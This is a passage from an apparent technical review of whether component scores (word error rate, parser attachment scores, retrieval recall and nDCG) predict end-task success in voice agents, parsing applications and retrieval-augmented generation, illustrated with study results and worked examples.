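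Individual calls varied widely around the straight line, and word error rate accounted for only 11% to 12% of the variation in whether a call succeeded. Some of this scatter is unavoidable, because the line predicts a probability while each call either succeeds or fails. But Sanders and colleagues also found that the eight systems differed in task completion even on sets of calls with the same average word error rate, about 21%. They attributed much of the difference to how well each system handled the conversation, which word error rate cannot measure.

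The flatter line in 2001 means that each error did less harm. Sanders and colleagues credited the developers, who had made their systems better at completing tasks despite recognition errors. The callers may also have contributed, because each volunteer in 2001 used a single system repeatedly and could learn to work around its faults, whereas each volunteer in 2000 called every system.

### Which errors spoil the action

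Modern voice assistants pass the transcript to a language model, which produces a tool call, a structured command to another program. Wang, Su and Xiong (2026), in *When Does an ASR Error Matter?*, measured how different recognition errors affect tool calls with their SpeechEvalX test. They took 594 spoken English requests, half from each of two existing benchmarks; 540 called for one tool and 54 for none. They gave the same language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a correct transcript of each request and the transcripts from three recognisers.

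| Transcript from | Word error rate | Correct actions | Loss against correct transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct transcript | 0% | 82.3% | |
| Whisper large-v3 | 6.3% | 74.9% | 7.4 points |
| SenseVoice-Small | 7.2% | 73.2% | 9.1 points |
| Paraformer-large | 8.1% | 71.9% | 10.4 points |

The word error rate ranked the three recognisers correctly. Three systems would fall into the right order by chance one time in six, so this is weak evidence by itself. However, the loss in correct actions was also nearly proportional to the word error rate, at 1.2 to 1.3 points for each point of word error rate. An integrator could have chosen the best of the three by word error rate alone. The scoring left numbers as written, so some of the counted errors may be differences of form, such as "22" for "twenty-two".

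Wang, Su and Xiong edited correct transcripts to find out which errors caused wrong actions. They used the 210 requests that allowed one unambiguous edit of every type they wanted to compare. For "Set the temperature to 22", they might change "the" to "a" in one version and "22" to "32" in another. Each is a single substitution, so the two versions have the same word error rate. The table gives the resulting drop in correct actions, with 95% confidence intervals.

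| Type of word edited | Drop in correct actions (points) | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Negation, such as "not" | 25.7 | 20.0 to 31.9 |
| Number | 21.9 | 16.7 to 27.6 |
| Name of a person, place or product | 17.1 | 12.4 to 22.4 |
| Word that selects the action | 12.4 | 8.1 to 17.1 |
| Other detail the tool needs | 9.5 | 5.7 to 13.8 |
| Function word, such as "the" | 2.9 | 0.5 to 5.7 |
| Other unimportant word | 1.4 | -0.5 to 3.8 |

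These figures are net of accidental corrections. Negation edits, for example, made 58 correct actions wrong and 4 wrong actions correct, a net loss of 54, or 25.7% of 210. The order of the types was the same with a second language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with a drop of 23.3 points for negations and 3.3 for function words.

Only 51 of the 210 number edits spoiled the action. One would expect most of them to, because a language model that receives "32" usually has no way to know that the user said 22, and the paper does not explain the result. The order of the error types, which was the same for both language models, is therefore safer to rely on than the exact figures.

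The frequency of each error matters as much as its harm. In the three recognisers' real transcripts, 42 had an error in a negation, and 20 of these led to a wrong action. Errors in names were more common but less likely to cause harm, with 37 of 128 transcripts leading to a wrong action. For errors in numbers, the figure was 35 of 104. A developer who could fix only one type of error would probably prevent more wrong actions by working on names or numbers than on negations. This estimate is rough because a transcript can contain several errors, any of which may have caused the wrong action.

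### Two invented recognisers

The measured harms can go into the harm-per-error formula. Suppose Recogniser C and Recogniser D each process 100 requests of ten words, with at most one error per request. Recogniser C makes 20 errors, a word error rate of 2%. Recogniser D makes 30, a rate of 3%, but most of them are in function words.

| Error type | Harm per error | Recogniser C | Recogniser D |
|---|---|---|---|
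| Negation | 0.257 | 2 | 1 |
| Number | 0.219 | 10 | 4 |
| Function word | 0.029 | 8 | 25 |
| All errors | | 20 | 30 |
| Correct actions lost | | 2.9 | 1.9 |

For Recogniser C, the loss is 2 × 0.257 + 10 × 0.219 + 8 × 0.029, or about 2.9 actions per 100 requests. The same calculation gives 1.9 for Recogniser D, which is the better choice even though it makes 50% more errors. The average harm per error is 0.15 for Recogniser C and 0.06 for Recogniser D.

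This conclusion holds even if function-word errors do as much damage as the data allow (0.057) and negation and number errors do as little (0.200 and 0.167). In that case, Recogniser D would still lose fewer actions, 2.3 against 2.5. To find out a recogniser's mix of errors, a builder has to sort a sample of them by type.

### Scoring only the important words

If errors in a few kinds of word cause most of the harm, a component score can count only those errors. In *EVA-Bench*, Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues (2026) tried such a score on complete voice agents. A simulated caller spoke with each agent in 213 scenarios, such as rebooking a flight, with five attempts at each. An attempt succeeded only if it left the scenario's database in exactly the right state.

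Seven of the agents were cascades, which chained a recogniser, a language model and a speech synthesiser. For these, Bogavelli and colleagues also measured accuracy on key entities, the share of confirmation codes, names, dates and similar items that the recogniser got right. A language model identified and checked these items. A confirmation code with one wrong character barely changes the word error rate of a long conversation, but the agent cannot find the booking with it.

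Across the seven cascades, the Pearson correlation between key-entity accuracy and task completion, which measures how close the points lie to a straight line, was 0.93. Agents that got fewer than 70% of the key entities right completed 37% of tasks on average, compared with 60% for the others.

With only seven systems, the estimate is imprecise, and by the standard formula the data are consistent with a true correlation anywhere between about 0.6 and 0.99. The agents also differed in their language models, not just their recognisers, so the comparison was not a swap test. Two agents used the same recogniser, Nova-3, but the one with GPT-5.4 completed 61% of tasks and the one with the smaller GPT-5.4 mini completed 47%. If builders tend to pair good recognisers with good language models, part of the correlation comes from that pairing.

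Another test in the same study gives better evidence that recognition errors cause failures. When the simulated caller spoke with a French accent, the cascades' task completion fell by an average of 10 points. Three agents that process speech without transcribing it showed no significant loss of accuracy. The accented caller also had a different voice, so the accent may not explain all of the drop.

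These results support choosing a component metric that counts the items the end task depends on. In the formula, this means leaving out errors that do almost no harm, so that the remaining errors are closer to equal in harm. However, to show that key-entity accuracy is a better guide than word error rate, a tester would have to compute both for the same systems and compare their correlations with task completion. The metric also has to be redefined for each application, because a word that is important in one can be unimportant in another.

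Recognition errors can even do almost no harm. For *RealWebAssist*, Ye, Shi and colleagues (2025) recorded people giving spoken instructions to an assistant that operated websites for them, and then had AI models work out where to click. Adding background noise raised the recogniser's word error rate from 1.4% to 28.1%, but the share of correctly executed steps fell only from 65.5% to 63.4%. Each added point of word error rate lowered the share of correct steps by less than 0.1 points, whereas in SpeechEvalX it lowered the share of correct actions by more than 1 point. Ye and colleagues suggest that the model used context to work out what the user meant. It was given the web page and a summary of earlier steps, which narrow down what an instruction can mean. Success on whole tasks fell from 8.4% to 6.5%, a difference of only two of the 107 tasks.

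Some spoken tasks depend little on the words. *PARSA-Bench* (Ranjbar Kalahroodi, Amini and colleagues, 2026) tested eight audio models on 16 tasks in Persian. Models that transcribed Persian more accurately were also better at translation, reading comprehension and finding names, but the link was much weaker for tasks such as recognising emotion. Within each model, too, badly transcribed recordings led to worse translations but hardly affected tasks that depend on the sound of the voice. These models do not pass a transcript to a separate component, so the result concerns which tasks need accurate words and does not measure the harm caused by a recogniser's errors.

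### Testing the language model alone

A voice agent can also fail when the transcript is perfect. In SpeechEvalX, the language model got 17.7% of actions wrong with the correct text. A score for the whole agent mixes these errors with the recogniser's, and an ordinary text test leaves out the difficulties of a phone call.

*MTVA-Bench* (Mishra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that falls between these two. The language model receives text like a speech recogniser's output, sometimes with a garbled word or a sentence split across messages, as happens when software wrongly decides that the caller has finished. Another language model plays the caller, and simulated tools respond to the commands the tested model sends. The test has 490 scenarios in seven languages. Half of the score is for completing the task and half is for how the model handles the conversation.

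Six of the seven models tested scored between 82.3% and 88.7% for choosing the right tool, but their overall scores ranged from 49.5 to 73.9 out of 100. Gemini 3.6 Flash, which scored highest for tool choice, came third overall. The six differed more in their scores for filling in the tool's details correctly (64.9% to 78.1%) and for completing what the caller had asked for (42.4% to 73.3%). A benchmark that scored only tool choice would have shown little difference between them.

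Some differences matter only in a voice application. GPT-5.2 made 2,672 of its 2,765 tool calls without telling the caller anything, so the line would have gone silent. Qwen3.8-27B wrote mostly in Latin letters in 43 of its 60 Hindi conversations, which a Hindi speech synthesiser cannot read properly.

The overall scores come partly from language models acting as judges, and Mishra and colleagues have not yet checked the judges' scores against human ratings. The test also gives little evidence of how well the models cope with recognition errors, because only 10 of the 490 scenarios contain a deliberately garbled word and another 43 contain a split message. A builder who has already chosen a recogniser can get more direct evidence by giving each candidate language model both that recogniser's transcripts and correct transcripts of the same requests, and comparing how much worse each model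 does on the recogniser's transcripts.

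## Sentence parsers: comparing systems with different output formats

A parser works out the grammatical structure of a sentence, such as which noun is the subject of which verb. Other programs use that structure, for example to extract facts from scientific papers. Speech recognisers all produce text, so a normaliser can remove most differences of form between their outputs. Parser outputs differ more deeply, because linguists have several defensible ways to describe the same sentence. To compare parsers that follow different descriptions, researchers have converted one description into another. They have also run contests that score the applications using the parsers rather than the parsers themselves.

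### One sentence in two schemes

Many parsers produce dependency trees. In a dependency tree, every word except one, the root, depends on another word, called its head, and a label names the relation between the two. An annotation scheme is a set of rules for choosing heads and labels. A treebank is a collection of thousands of sentences with reference analyses written by people following a scheme. Developers train parsers on part of a treebank and test them on the rest.

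Universal Dependencies (UD) is a scheme for describing many languages in the same way. It usually makes content words, such as nouns and adjectives, the heads. Surface Syntactic Universal Dependencies (SUD) instead chooses as head the word that determines where a phrase can appear in a sentence, such as the preposition "about" in "about this". The table shows how the two schemes analyse "I'm happy about this."

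| Word | Head and relation in UD | Head and relation in SUD |
|---|---|---|
| I | happy (subject) | 'm (subject) |
| 'm | happy (linking verb) | none (root) |
| happy | none (root) | 'm (complement) |
| about | this (preposition) | happy (modifier) |
| this | happy (oblique) | about (object) |
| . | happy (punctuation) | 'm (punctuation) |

In UD, an oblique is a noun or pronoun that typically attaches through a preposition. Both analyses are correct, and a reader who knows the schemes can work out either one from the other.

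The usual component score for a parser is the labelled attachment score (LAS), the percentage of words that have both the right head and the right label. No word in the table has the same head in both schemes, so a SUD parser that analysed this sentence perfectly would score 0% against the UD reference, and vice versa. Most sentences differ less. In "Peter talked to Mary", "Peter" and "talked" have the same position in both schemes, and only "to" and "Mary" differ.

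Scores are not comparable when each parser is tested on its own scheme's treebank, because schemes with many labels give a parser more chances to be wrong. A parser trained and tested on the same treebank can also get credit for repeating the treebank's mistakes. Clark and Curran (2007), in *Formalism-Independent Parser Evaluation with CCG and DepBank*, describe a treebank in which every modifier in a string of nouns attaches to the last noun, because its source did not record the correct grouping.

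### What conversion costs

Clark and Curran tried to compare two parsers by converting the output of one into the other's format. Their own parser used combinatory categorial grammar, or CCG, which gives each word a detailed category stating what it can combine with. The other parser, RASP, already produced the type of relation used in the test set, 560 newspaper sentences from the DepBank collection. Clark and Curran had to write conversion rules for 425 word categories, and many categories needed different rules in different contexts. DepBank and the CCG treebank also mark different words as heads. In "The group said it would consider withholding royalty payments", DepBank links "said" to "consider", but the CCG treebank links it to "would".

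Clark and Curran used an oracle test to measure how much the conversion itself lowered a parser's score. They converted the CCG treebank's reference analyses, which stand for the output of a perfect parser, and scored the result against DepBank. These scored only 77.9%, rising to 84.8% after they added rules to correct the most obvious differences, such as the treatment of "and".

With the improved conversion, the real CCG parser scored 81.9% and RASP scored 76.3%. The CCG parser lost 15 points to the conversion and only 3 more to its own errors. Its win is convincing because it came despite the conversion loss. However, the ranking depended on how much work went into the converter. If Clark and Curran had stopped at the first version of their rules, even a perfect CCG parser would have beaten RASP by less than 2 points, and the real one would probably have lost.

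Clark and Curran (2009), in *Comparing the Accuracy of CCG and Penn Treebank Parsers*, repeated the exercise with the Berkeley parser, whose output follows the format of the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of analysed newspaper text. Although the CCG treebank was itself derived from the Penn Treebank, a perfect CCG parser would score only 94.4% after its output was converted back, and only 961 of the 2,407 test sentences converted without loss.

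| Test sentences | Perfect CCG parser | Real CCG parser | Berkeley parser |
|---|---|---|---|
| 961 that converted without loss | 100% | 92.9% | 93.4% |
| All 2,407 | 94.4% | 85.5% | 89.5% |

On the full set, the Berkeley parser appears to be 4 points better. On the sentences where conversion does no damage, the difference between the parsers is not statistically significant. Those sentences are somewhat shorter than usual, so this result does not show that the parsers are equally good on long ones. Clark and Curran pointed out that even a converter with a ceiling of 98% would be too lossy, because researchers at the time were reporting improvements of a few tenths of a point.

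Conversion is easier between schemes designed for it, but it still produces errors. The designers of SUD intended it to carry the same information as UD, and conversion between them is lossless in most cases. Inria's *Head change for copula*, a note by developers of a converter, gives a French exception: "Le dessert était bon d'après ma femme" ("The dessert was good according to my wife"). When the converter makes "était" the head in place of "bon", it must also decide whether to move "d'après ma femme" to the new head. The phrase should move in this sentence, but a rule that always moves such phrases makes errors in others.

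Testers can also loosen the scoring instead of converting the output. *Parsing the Switch* (2025), a paper on language models that analyse conversations mixing two languages, treats groups of similar labels as equivalent, because the standard score marks acceptable alternatives as errors. The paper calls for a more flexible standard for such text. Grouping labels helps when two analyses differ only in their labels, but it would not help with the SUD analysis in the table, in which every head is different.

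### Using applications as the common test

If two formats have no common reference, testers can still compare how useful they are to an application. Elming, Johannsen and colleagues (2013) did this for four annotation schemes in *Down-stream effects of tree-to-dependency conversions*. They trained the same parser on the same newspaper text in each scheme and used its output in five applications.

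The Yamada-Matsumoto scheme had the best attachment score and was also the best for finding which words a negation applies to, scoring 67.9 against 61.6 for the English Web Treebank scheme. The Web Treebank scheme had the lowest attachment score, partly because of a mismatch between treebank versions, but it came first in three of four tests of semantic role labelling, the task of working out who did what to whom. The choice of scheme alone could therefore change which parser suited an application.

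The Extrinsic Parser Evaluation contests ran this kind of experiment as a shared service. *Call for Participation* (Oepen, 2017) invited anyone who could parse English text into a graph of relations between words. Teams submitted their parsers' output for a fixed collection of texts, and the organisers ran the applications.

The contests needed an interface that would accept nearly any format, so the organisers defined a general graph. Each node stands for a piece of the text and records its position by counting characters. Labelled arrows connect the nodes, and a node can carry information such as a part-of-speech tag (noun, verb and so on) or a lemma, the dictionary form of a word. A node may cover part of a word, overlap another node or cover no text. The UD and SUD trees for "I'm happy about this" both fit into this graph with their heads and labels unchanged. Because positions refer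 to characters, parsers can divide the text into words and sentences differently.

The organisers chose three existing applications that rely on grammar.

| Application | What it looks for | What it uses from the parser |
|---|---|---|
| Event extraction | Biological events in research texts, such as one protein blocking another | Relations between words and one tag per word, but no lemmas |
| Negation resolution | The words and event that a negation such as "not" applies to, in Conan Doyle's stories | Relations, tags and lemmas |
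| Opinion analysis | The person or group holding an opinion | Mainly chains of relations between words |

The organisers scored each application by F1, a number out of 100 that combines precision and recall, and averaged the three scores. They gave the negation application the correct negation words. They also gave the opinion application the correct opinion phrases, so it only had to find who held each opinion. Supplying these answers made the scores more sensitive to the parser, but less like the results a user of the finished application would get.

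The organisers also retrained every application for every parser. Otherwise, the contest would mainly have measured how closely each parser's output matched the format an application was already trained on. For instance, an application trained on UD trees to find the subject under "happy" would fail on a SUD tree, where the subject is under "'m". In 2018, the retraining included trying about 6,400 settings of the negation application for each parser.

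Retraining cannot make an application use information that it was not designed to look for. In *Team Szeged @ EPE 2017 shared task*, Szántó and Farkas (2017) used the flexibility of the graph format to add nodes for whole phrases in one experiment and to combine a parser's ten best analyses in another. Both additions lowered the average score. They suggested that the ten analyses did not help because the applications were designed to extract information from ordinary dependency trees. The competition was therefore not neutral between formats, even though its common interface accepted all of them.

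### The 2017 contest: many formats

Oepen, Øvrelid and colleagues (2017) report in *The 2017 Shared Task on Extrinsic Parser Evaluation* that nine teams submitted 49 runs to the first contest. The teams chose their own formats and training data, which ranged from about 200,000 to 1.7 million tokens (words and punctuation marks). A joint team from Stanford and Paris won with an average score of 60.51, ahead of Szeged with 58.57.

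The rules let teams try formats that no existing treebank comparison could have covered, but they made the ranking hard to interpret. Fares, Oepen and colleagues (2018), in *The 2018 Shared Task on Extrinsic Parser Evaluation*, report that entries differed in their parser, their format, how they divided the text into words and sentences, and the amount and type of their training data. Any of these could explain a gap between two teams.

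The winners, Schuster, Villemonte de la Clergerie and colleagues (2017), wrote in *Paris and Stanford at EPE 2017* that their results were "not fully comparable" with other teams' because they had probably used the most training data. Their data included biomedical text and fiction, the types of text in two of the applications. They also submitted many runs, which made the problem easier to see. Their best run trained only on newspaper text scored 59.08, so it would still have won, but by 0.5 points instead of 1.9.

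Schuster and colleagues also compared formats while keeping the parser and the training sentences the same. A basic UD tree scored 49.55 on event extraction, 55.98 on negation and 63.50 on opinion analysis. DM, a format that focuses on the relations between a verb and its participants, scored higher on negation (59.78) but lower on event extraction (46.04) and opinion analysis (57.37). The event and negation applications had originally used a close relative of UD, which might have put DM at a disadvantage, but this is unlikely to explain every difference because DM scored higher on negation.

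There was also some evidence that component scores predict application results. Of two UD parsers trained on the same data, the one with the higher attachment score (91.13 compared with 88.99) also had the higher average application score (59.54 compared with 56.26). Schuster and colleagues called this evidence anecdotal because it comes from only two parsers.

### The 2018 contest: one format

For the second contest, the organisers required every parser to produce basic UD trees and limited training to the English UD treebanks, so differences between teams had fewer possible causes. Sixteen teams took part, and the organisers added a baseline parser. The contest ran alongside a larger competition that scored parsers against UD reference analyses, so most parsers now had both component and application scores.

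However, the organisers gave up trying to find out which format is most useful, the question that had motivated the graph interface. Application results were also lower than in 2017. The best parser overall in 2018 scored 49.66 on events, 58.45 on negation and 60.46 on opinions, while the 2017 winner had scored 50.23, 66.16 and 65.14. The organisers had modified two of the applications between the contests, but one parser entered both years in similar form, and its scores changed by less than 2 points on each application. Most of the drop on negation and opinions must therefore have another cause. Fares and colleagues suggested several reasons, including the small amount of training data and the restriction to trees.

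A team from Melbourne accidentally trained its parser on additional newspaper and biomedical text, and the organisers excluded it from the ranking. Its average of 59.10 was 2.9 points above the official winner, more than the gap between the first and last official entries. *An improved neural network model for joint POS tagging and dependency parsing* (2018) describes the parser. The same team used the permitted data in the main competition and came only tenth of 17 by attachment score, so the extra data probably explains most of the parser's lead.

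### How well component scores predicted the results

To compare component and application scores, Fares and colleagues needed parsers that had not changed between the two competitions. They surveyed the teams and excluded those that did not reply or had used a different version, leaving nine parsers. For these, they computed rank correlations between several component scores and the results on each application. The last column uses each parser's average rank across the three applications.

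| Component score | Events | Negation | Opinions | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attachment score (LAS) | 0.57 | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Morphology-aware score (MLAS) | 0.63 | 0.23 | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| Coarse part-of-speech tags | 0.71 | 0.17 | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| Fine part-of-speech tags | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.27 | 0.65 |
| Lemmas | 0.09 | 0.71 | 0.39 | 0.68 |

Universal Dependencies' *Evaluation* gives the rules for these scores. LAS counts every word and punctuation mark equally. MLAS, the morphology-aware score, counts only content words, and a word is correct only if further details are also right, including its coarse part-of-speech tag, features such as tense and number, and the function words attached to it, such as "the" or "has".

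The correlation with the average rank was 0.67 for LAS and 0.88 for MLAS. MLAS probably correlated better partly because it ignores some errors that do little harm, such as a misplaced comma. It also depends on coarse tags, which predicted the average rank equally well. MLAS scores morphological features too, but these cannot be the direct reason for the difference, because none of the three applications used them.

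For negation, by contrast, the correlation with LAS was only 0.05. Parsers that did well on events even tended to do badly on negation, with a correlation of -0.41 between the two. The applications differ because they use different parts of a parser's output. Event extraction doesn't use lemmas, so lemma errors hardly mattered there, though they were harmful in another application. The negation application worked better with fine tags, which distinguish between forms of a verb, for example, for every parser that provided them. Finding who holds an opinion depends on chains of relations, which the attachment scores measure.

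According to *82 Treebanks, 34 Models* (2018), the Uppsala team's parser came second on events, first on opinions and last of 16 on negation. It was one of the few that did not predict fine tags, and Fares and colleagues think this was an important reason for its poor result on negation. Other results remain unexplained. For example, the Turku parser tied for first place on negation but came near the bottom on event extraction, even though the event application also came from Turku.

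Nine systems are too few to measure these correlations precisely. With so few, a rank correlation must reach about 0.7 to be statistically significant, so the 0.67 for LAS falls just short. By the usual approximation, the data are consistent with a true value between about 0 and 0.9 for LAS, and between about 0.5 and 0.97 for MLAS. These ranges overlap too much to conclude from the contest that MLAS is the better guide. The true correlation between LAS and negation could be from about -0.6 to 0.7.

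The formula for ρ shows how much a single parser can matter. For nine systems it becomes

ρ = 1 − Σd² / 120

A correlation of 0.67 corresponds to a sum of squared rank differences (Σd²) of 40, and 0.88 to a sum of 14. A single parser whose two ranks differ by five places adds 25 to the sum, almost the whole difference of 26. Ranks can easily shift this much when results are close, and fewer than 0.4 points separated the first five parsers in the official ranking.

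Two unusual parsers, from Uppsala and IBM, also affected the correlations. Neither predicted fine tags, so both ranked very low on that score, and both did badly on negation. This raised the correlation between fine tags and negation, but lowered the one between LAS and negation because the Uppsala parser had a good LAS. Without these two parsers, the correlations might have been quite different. Fares and colleagues also examined dozens of correlations, and the highest of many noisy estimates tends to be too high.

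### A reward for chopping up sentences

One application score in the 2018 contest was wrong because of how the scorer worked. ArmParser came 16th of 17 on the combined component scores, and the only entry below it had scored zero on everything. Its attachment score was 60.52, compared with 82.44 for the Turku parser, and it came last on opinion analysis. Yet ArmParser and the Turku parser both scored 59.74 on negation, the best result in the official ranking.

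The organisers found that ArmParser had split the 1,089 sentences of the negation test into more than 2,000 pieces. The negation scorer came from an earlier competition and required every system to use the same sentences. To make it work with parsers that divided the text differently, the organisers transferred the reference answers onto each parser's pieces. Shorter pieces received shorter reference answers, which were easier to match exactly.

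Suppose the text is "I did not find the letter in the desk". The reference answer includes "find the letter in the desk" among the words that "not" applies to, and the application gets credit only if it marks all of them. If a parser ends the sentence after "letter", the reference answer for the piece containing "not" ends there too. The application then no longer has to decide whether "not" applies to "in the desk", which is the kind of question a parser is supposed to help with.

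The component scorer handled the same fault correctly. It matched words to the reference by their position in the text, regardless of the parser's sentence boundaries. A false boundary lowered the parser's score because any relation that should have crossed it was missing. In this case, ArmParser's intrinsic score was right and its extrinsic score was wrong. ArmParser does not appear to have been among the nine parsers in the correlation study, so this error probably did not distort those figures.

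Later tools for scoring parsers take the opposite approach to the negation scorer. *jp-evalb* (2024) first aligns the sentences, merging those whose boundaries differ, and then aligns the words, so that both sides cover the same text. *Foundations and Evaluations in NLP* (2025) proposes the same kind of alignment. In the example, this would rejoin the two pieces and keep the full reference answer.

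*AfriSUD* (2026), a collection of SUD treebanks for African languages, avoids the problem when testing language models as parsers. Each model receives one sentence at a time with the correct list of its words, and supplies only the lemmas, tags, heads and labels. The same reference answers therefore apply to every model, but the test does not measure how well a model divides raw text into words, which an application using the model would also need.

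## Document readers and retrievers that supply a language model

In the parsing contests, every application was retrained for every parser because each application depended on the form of its input. A language model accepts any text, so almost any component can supply its input. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a common arrangement, software searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to a user's question and gives them to a language model, which writes the answer. Each component before the language model has its own standard scores, and studies published in 2026 seem to disagree about whether those scores predict answer quality.

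### From page to answer

A company might want to let its staff ask questions about its policies, many of which exist only as scans. A document reader turns each page into text by optical character recognition (OCR), and another program cuts the text into passages. The retriever then picks the passages most likely to help with a question. Many retrievers use an embedding model, which turns text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers, and pick the passages whose numbers are nearest to the question's. Older retrievers, such as BM25, match words instead. Some applications add a reranker, a slower model that puts the top results in a better order.

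Builders limit the space for retrieved passages because long prompts cost more and irrelevant text can make the model's answers worse. A packing step decides what goes into the prompt, often by cutting off the list of passages when the space runs out. The language model then writes an answer using both the packed text and what it learned in training, so it can sometimes answer correctly even when every earlier component has failed.

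### Scoring a ranked list

The usual score for a retriever is recall at k, the share of all the relevant passages that appear among its first k results:

recall@k = relevant passages in the first k results / relevant passages in the collection

Recall does not depend on the order of the results. Normalised discounted cumulative gain (nDCG) gives more credit for relevant passages near the top. A relevant passage at rank i adds 1 / log₂(i + 1) to the total, which is 1 at rank 1, 0.63 at rank 2 and 0.5 at rank 3. nDCG is the total for the first k results divided by the total for the best possible ranking.

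In an invented example, an employee asks when a refund scheme starts, who qualifies and how to claim. The collection has five relevant passages. Three give the start date, one explains who qualifies and one explains how to claim. Two retrievers return these results:

| Rank | Retriever E | Retriever F |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Start date | Start date |
| 2 | Start date | Irrelevant |
| 3 | Start date | Who qualifies |
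| 4 | Irrelevant | Irrelevant |
| 5 | Irrelevant | How to claim |
| Recall@5 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| nDCG@5 | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| Subtopic recall@5 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| α-nDCG@5 | 0.59 | 0.77 |

Retriever E scores 1 + 0.63 + 0.5 = 2.13. The best possible ranking, with relevant passages in all five places, scores 2.95, so Retriever E's nDCG is 0.72. Retriever E does at least as well as the other retriever on recall and nDCG, but a language model given Retriever E's passages can answer only one part of the question.

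The last two rows measure coverage, or how many distinct facts the results supply. Subtopic recall is the share of the needed facts that appear in the first k results. α-nDCG works like nDCG but gives a passage less credit for a fact that earlier passages contain (here, the credit is halved for each one).

Recall also requires the total number of relevant passages, which is unknown for a large collection that keeps changing. Schwartz, Vasilyev and Sawaya (2025), in *How Important is Recall for Measuring Retrieval Quality?*, describe three ways to handle this: build a fixed test collection, estimate the total, or use a score that does not need it. They also found that the best k depends on the documents. On abstracts of scientific papers, answers were best when k was close to the number of relevant passages. On simpler texts, such as single sentences from Wikipedia, adding passages kept helping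 for longer.

### Relevant passages and useful ones

A relevant passage does not always help a language model. Tian, Ganguly and Macdonald (2026), in *Predicting Retrieval Utility and Answer Quality in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, define the usefulness U of a set of passages as the difference it makes to the answer:

U = P(answer with the passages) − P(answer without them)

where P is a score for answer quality. They give the example of a question about who won the most MVP awards in the NBA. The model correctly answered "Kareem Abdul-Jabbar" without any passages. It then received a relevant passage saying that a player had won the award a record six times, but the passage left out the player's name, and the model got the answer wrong. If a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, U is −1. A passage that confirms what the model already knows has a U of 0, however relevant it is.

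Tian and colleagues also tried to predict usefulness from estimates of the results' relevance, but the best single estimate had a rank correlation of only 0.20 with usefulness. Even so, the choice of retriever made a large difference. They gave Llama-3-8B, a fairly small language model, the top two Wikipedia passages for each of 3,610 questions. They scored the answers by F1, which here measures word overlap with a reference answer. The average F1 was 0.33 with BM25, 0.40 with BM25 and a reranker, and 0.48 with E5, an embedding model.

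### Answers lost in packing

Recall measures what the retriever found, but the language model receives only the text kept when the results are packed into its input. *Recall Is Not Enough* (Bala, 2026) measured the difference on HotpotQA, a set of questions whose answers require facts from more than one Wikipedia article. The packed text was limited to 160 tokens (words or parts of words), or roughly 120 words, and a language model with 3 billion parameters used it to answer the questions.

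Recall at 5 explained 8.5% of the variance in answer quality. Adding whether the correct answer's words appeared in the text packed for the language model raised this to 25.7%. On two similar sets of questions, the same addition explained a further 23% and 27% of the variance. Among 7,739 results where the retriever had found every relevant document, packing dropped the answer in 27%. The average F1 was 0.61 when the answer remained and 0.20 when it did not. Bala notes that some of the 27% still contained the answer in other words, which the check missed.

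The low figure for recall partly reflects the study's design. Bala pooled results from several packing methods that all used the same retrieved passages, so recall could not explain any difference between the methods. The study also used only one retriever. It therefore shows that recall is a poor predictor of which questions the application will get right, but not whether a retriever with higher recall would have produced better answers on average.

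Bala's packing budgets, which ranged from 96 to 224 tokens, were also much tighter than in many applications. Some of the other studies here gave the model ten or more whole passages. With a larger budget, packing would probably lose fewer answers.

Bala varied how documents were packed into the prompt to test whether a model does better when the prompt contains the answer. One method fitted in more of the relevant documents without making the answer more likely to survive, and answer quality did not improve. Another compressed the passages by deleting words, which destroyed the answer more often. Its F1 was 0.33, compared with 0.40 for cutting the list of passages off at the limit and 0.45 for the best method, which chose passages that complemented each other. The best method still beat cutting the list off with models of up to 32 billion parameters, so a stronger language model did not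 make up for poor packing.

A builder with reference answers can check, without running the language model, whether those answers remain in the packed text. The check fails when a correct answer can take many forms. For long answers, Bala instead counted how many of the reference answer's words appeared close together in the packed text. This count correlated at 0.32 with answer quality on a set of questions for experts.

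### Cutting recall from 1.0 to 0.4

Dimitropoulos (2026), in *ANN Search*, reported that answers hardly changed when recall fell by more than half. Finding the passages whose numerical representations are nearest to the question's is slow in a large collection, so most retrievers use a faster search that misses some of them. The study uses "recall" as specialists in such searches do, to mean the share of the true nearest passages that the faster search returns, whether or not those passages are relevant.

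Dimitropoulos lowered this recall artificially. At a recall of 0.4, the language model, Llama 3.1 8B, received four of the ten nearest passages and the six that ranked next after those ten. The test covered five sets of questions, three with reference answers written by people. On those three, an automatic grade out of 10 varied by less than 1% as recall fell from 1.0 to 0.4. On HotpotQA, it stayed between 9.13 and 9.19.

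One explanation is that the substitutes were about as good as the passages they replaced. They were nearly as close to the question, and several passages may contain the same fact. The passage with the answer may also have been among the four that Dimitropoulos kept in the prompt.

Another possibility is that the model had already learned the answers. HotpotQA comes from Wikipedia, which is usually in language models' training data, and Dimitropoulos reports no test of the model without passages. Tian and colleagues found that a model of similar size from the same family did much better on Wikipedia questions with a better retriever, so memory alone is unlikely to explain a flat result. But their questions were different, and how much memory contributed is unknown.

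The grades may also have been too lenient to show a difference. They averaged about 9 out of 10 on all five question sets, but the HotpotQA answers scored only 0.52 to 0.55 for similarity in meaning to the human answers, where 1 is a perfect match. For the two sets without human answers, the reference was the same model's answer from the exact search results, so the test measured whether the answers stayed the same rather than whether they were correct.

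Running the same questions without passages, and again with random passages, would help distinguish these explanations. If the grades stayed near 9, the test could not detect a bad retriever. If they fell sharply, the substitutes must have been good enough.

Dimitropoulos proposes replacing recall with a score that compares the distances of the returned passages with those of the true nearest ones. This score stayed above 0.93 throughout and matched the nearly flat answer quality much better than recall did, but a constant score of 1 would also have matched it well. The best argument for the proposal is that it could save computation. Reaching 0.95 on recall took, on average, between 1.9 and 9.4 times as many distance calculations as reaching 0.95 on the new score, depending on the search method. If near misses are harmless, those extra calculations give users no noticeable benefit.

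### When coverage scores predict the output

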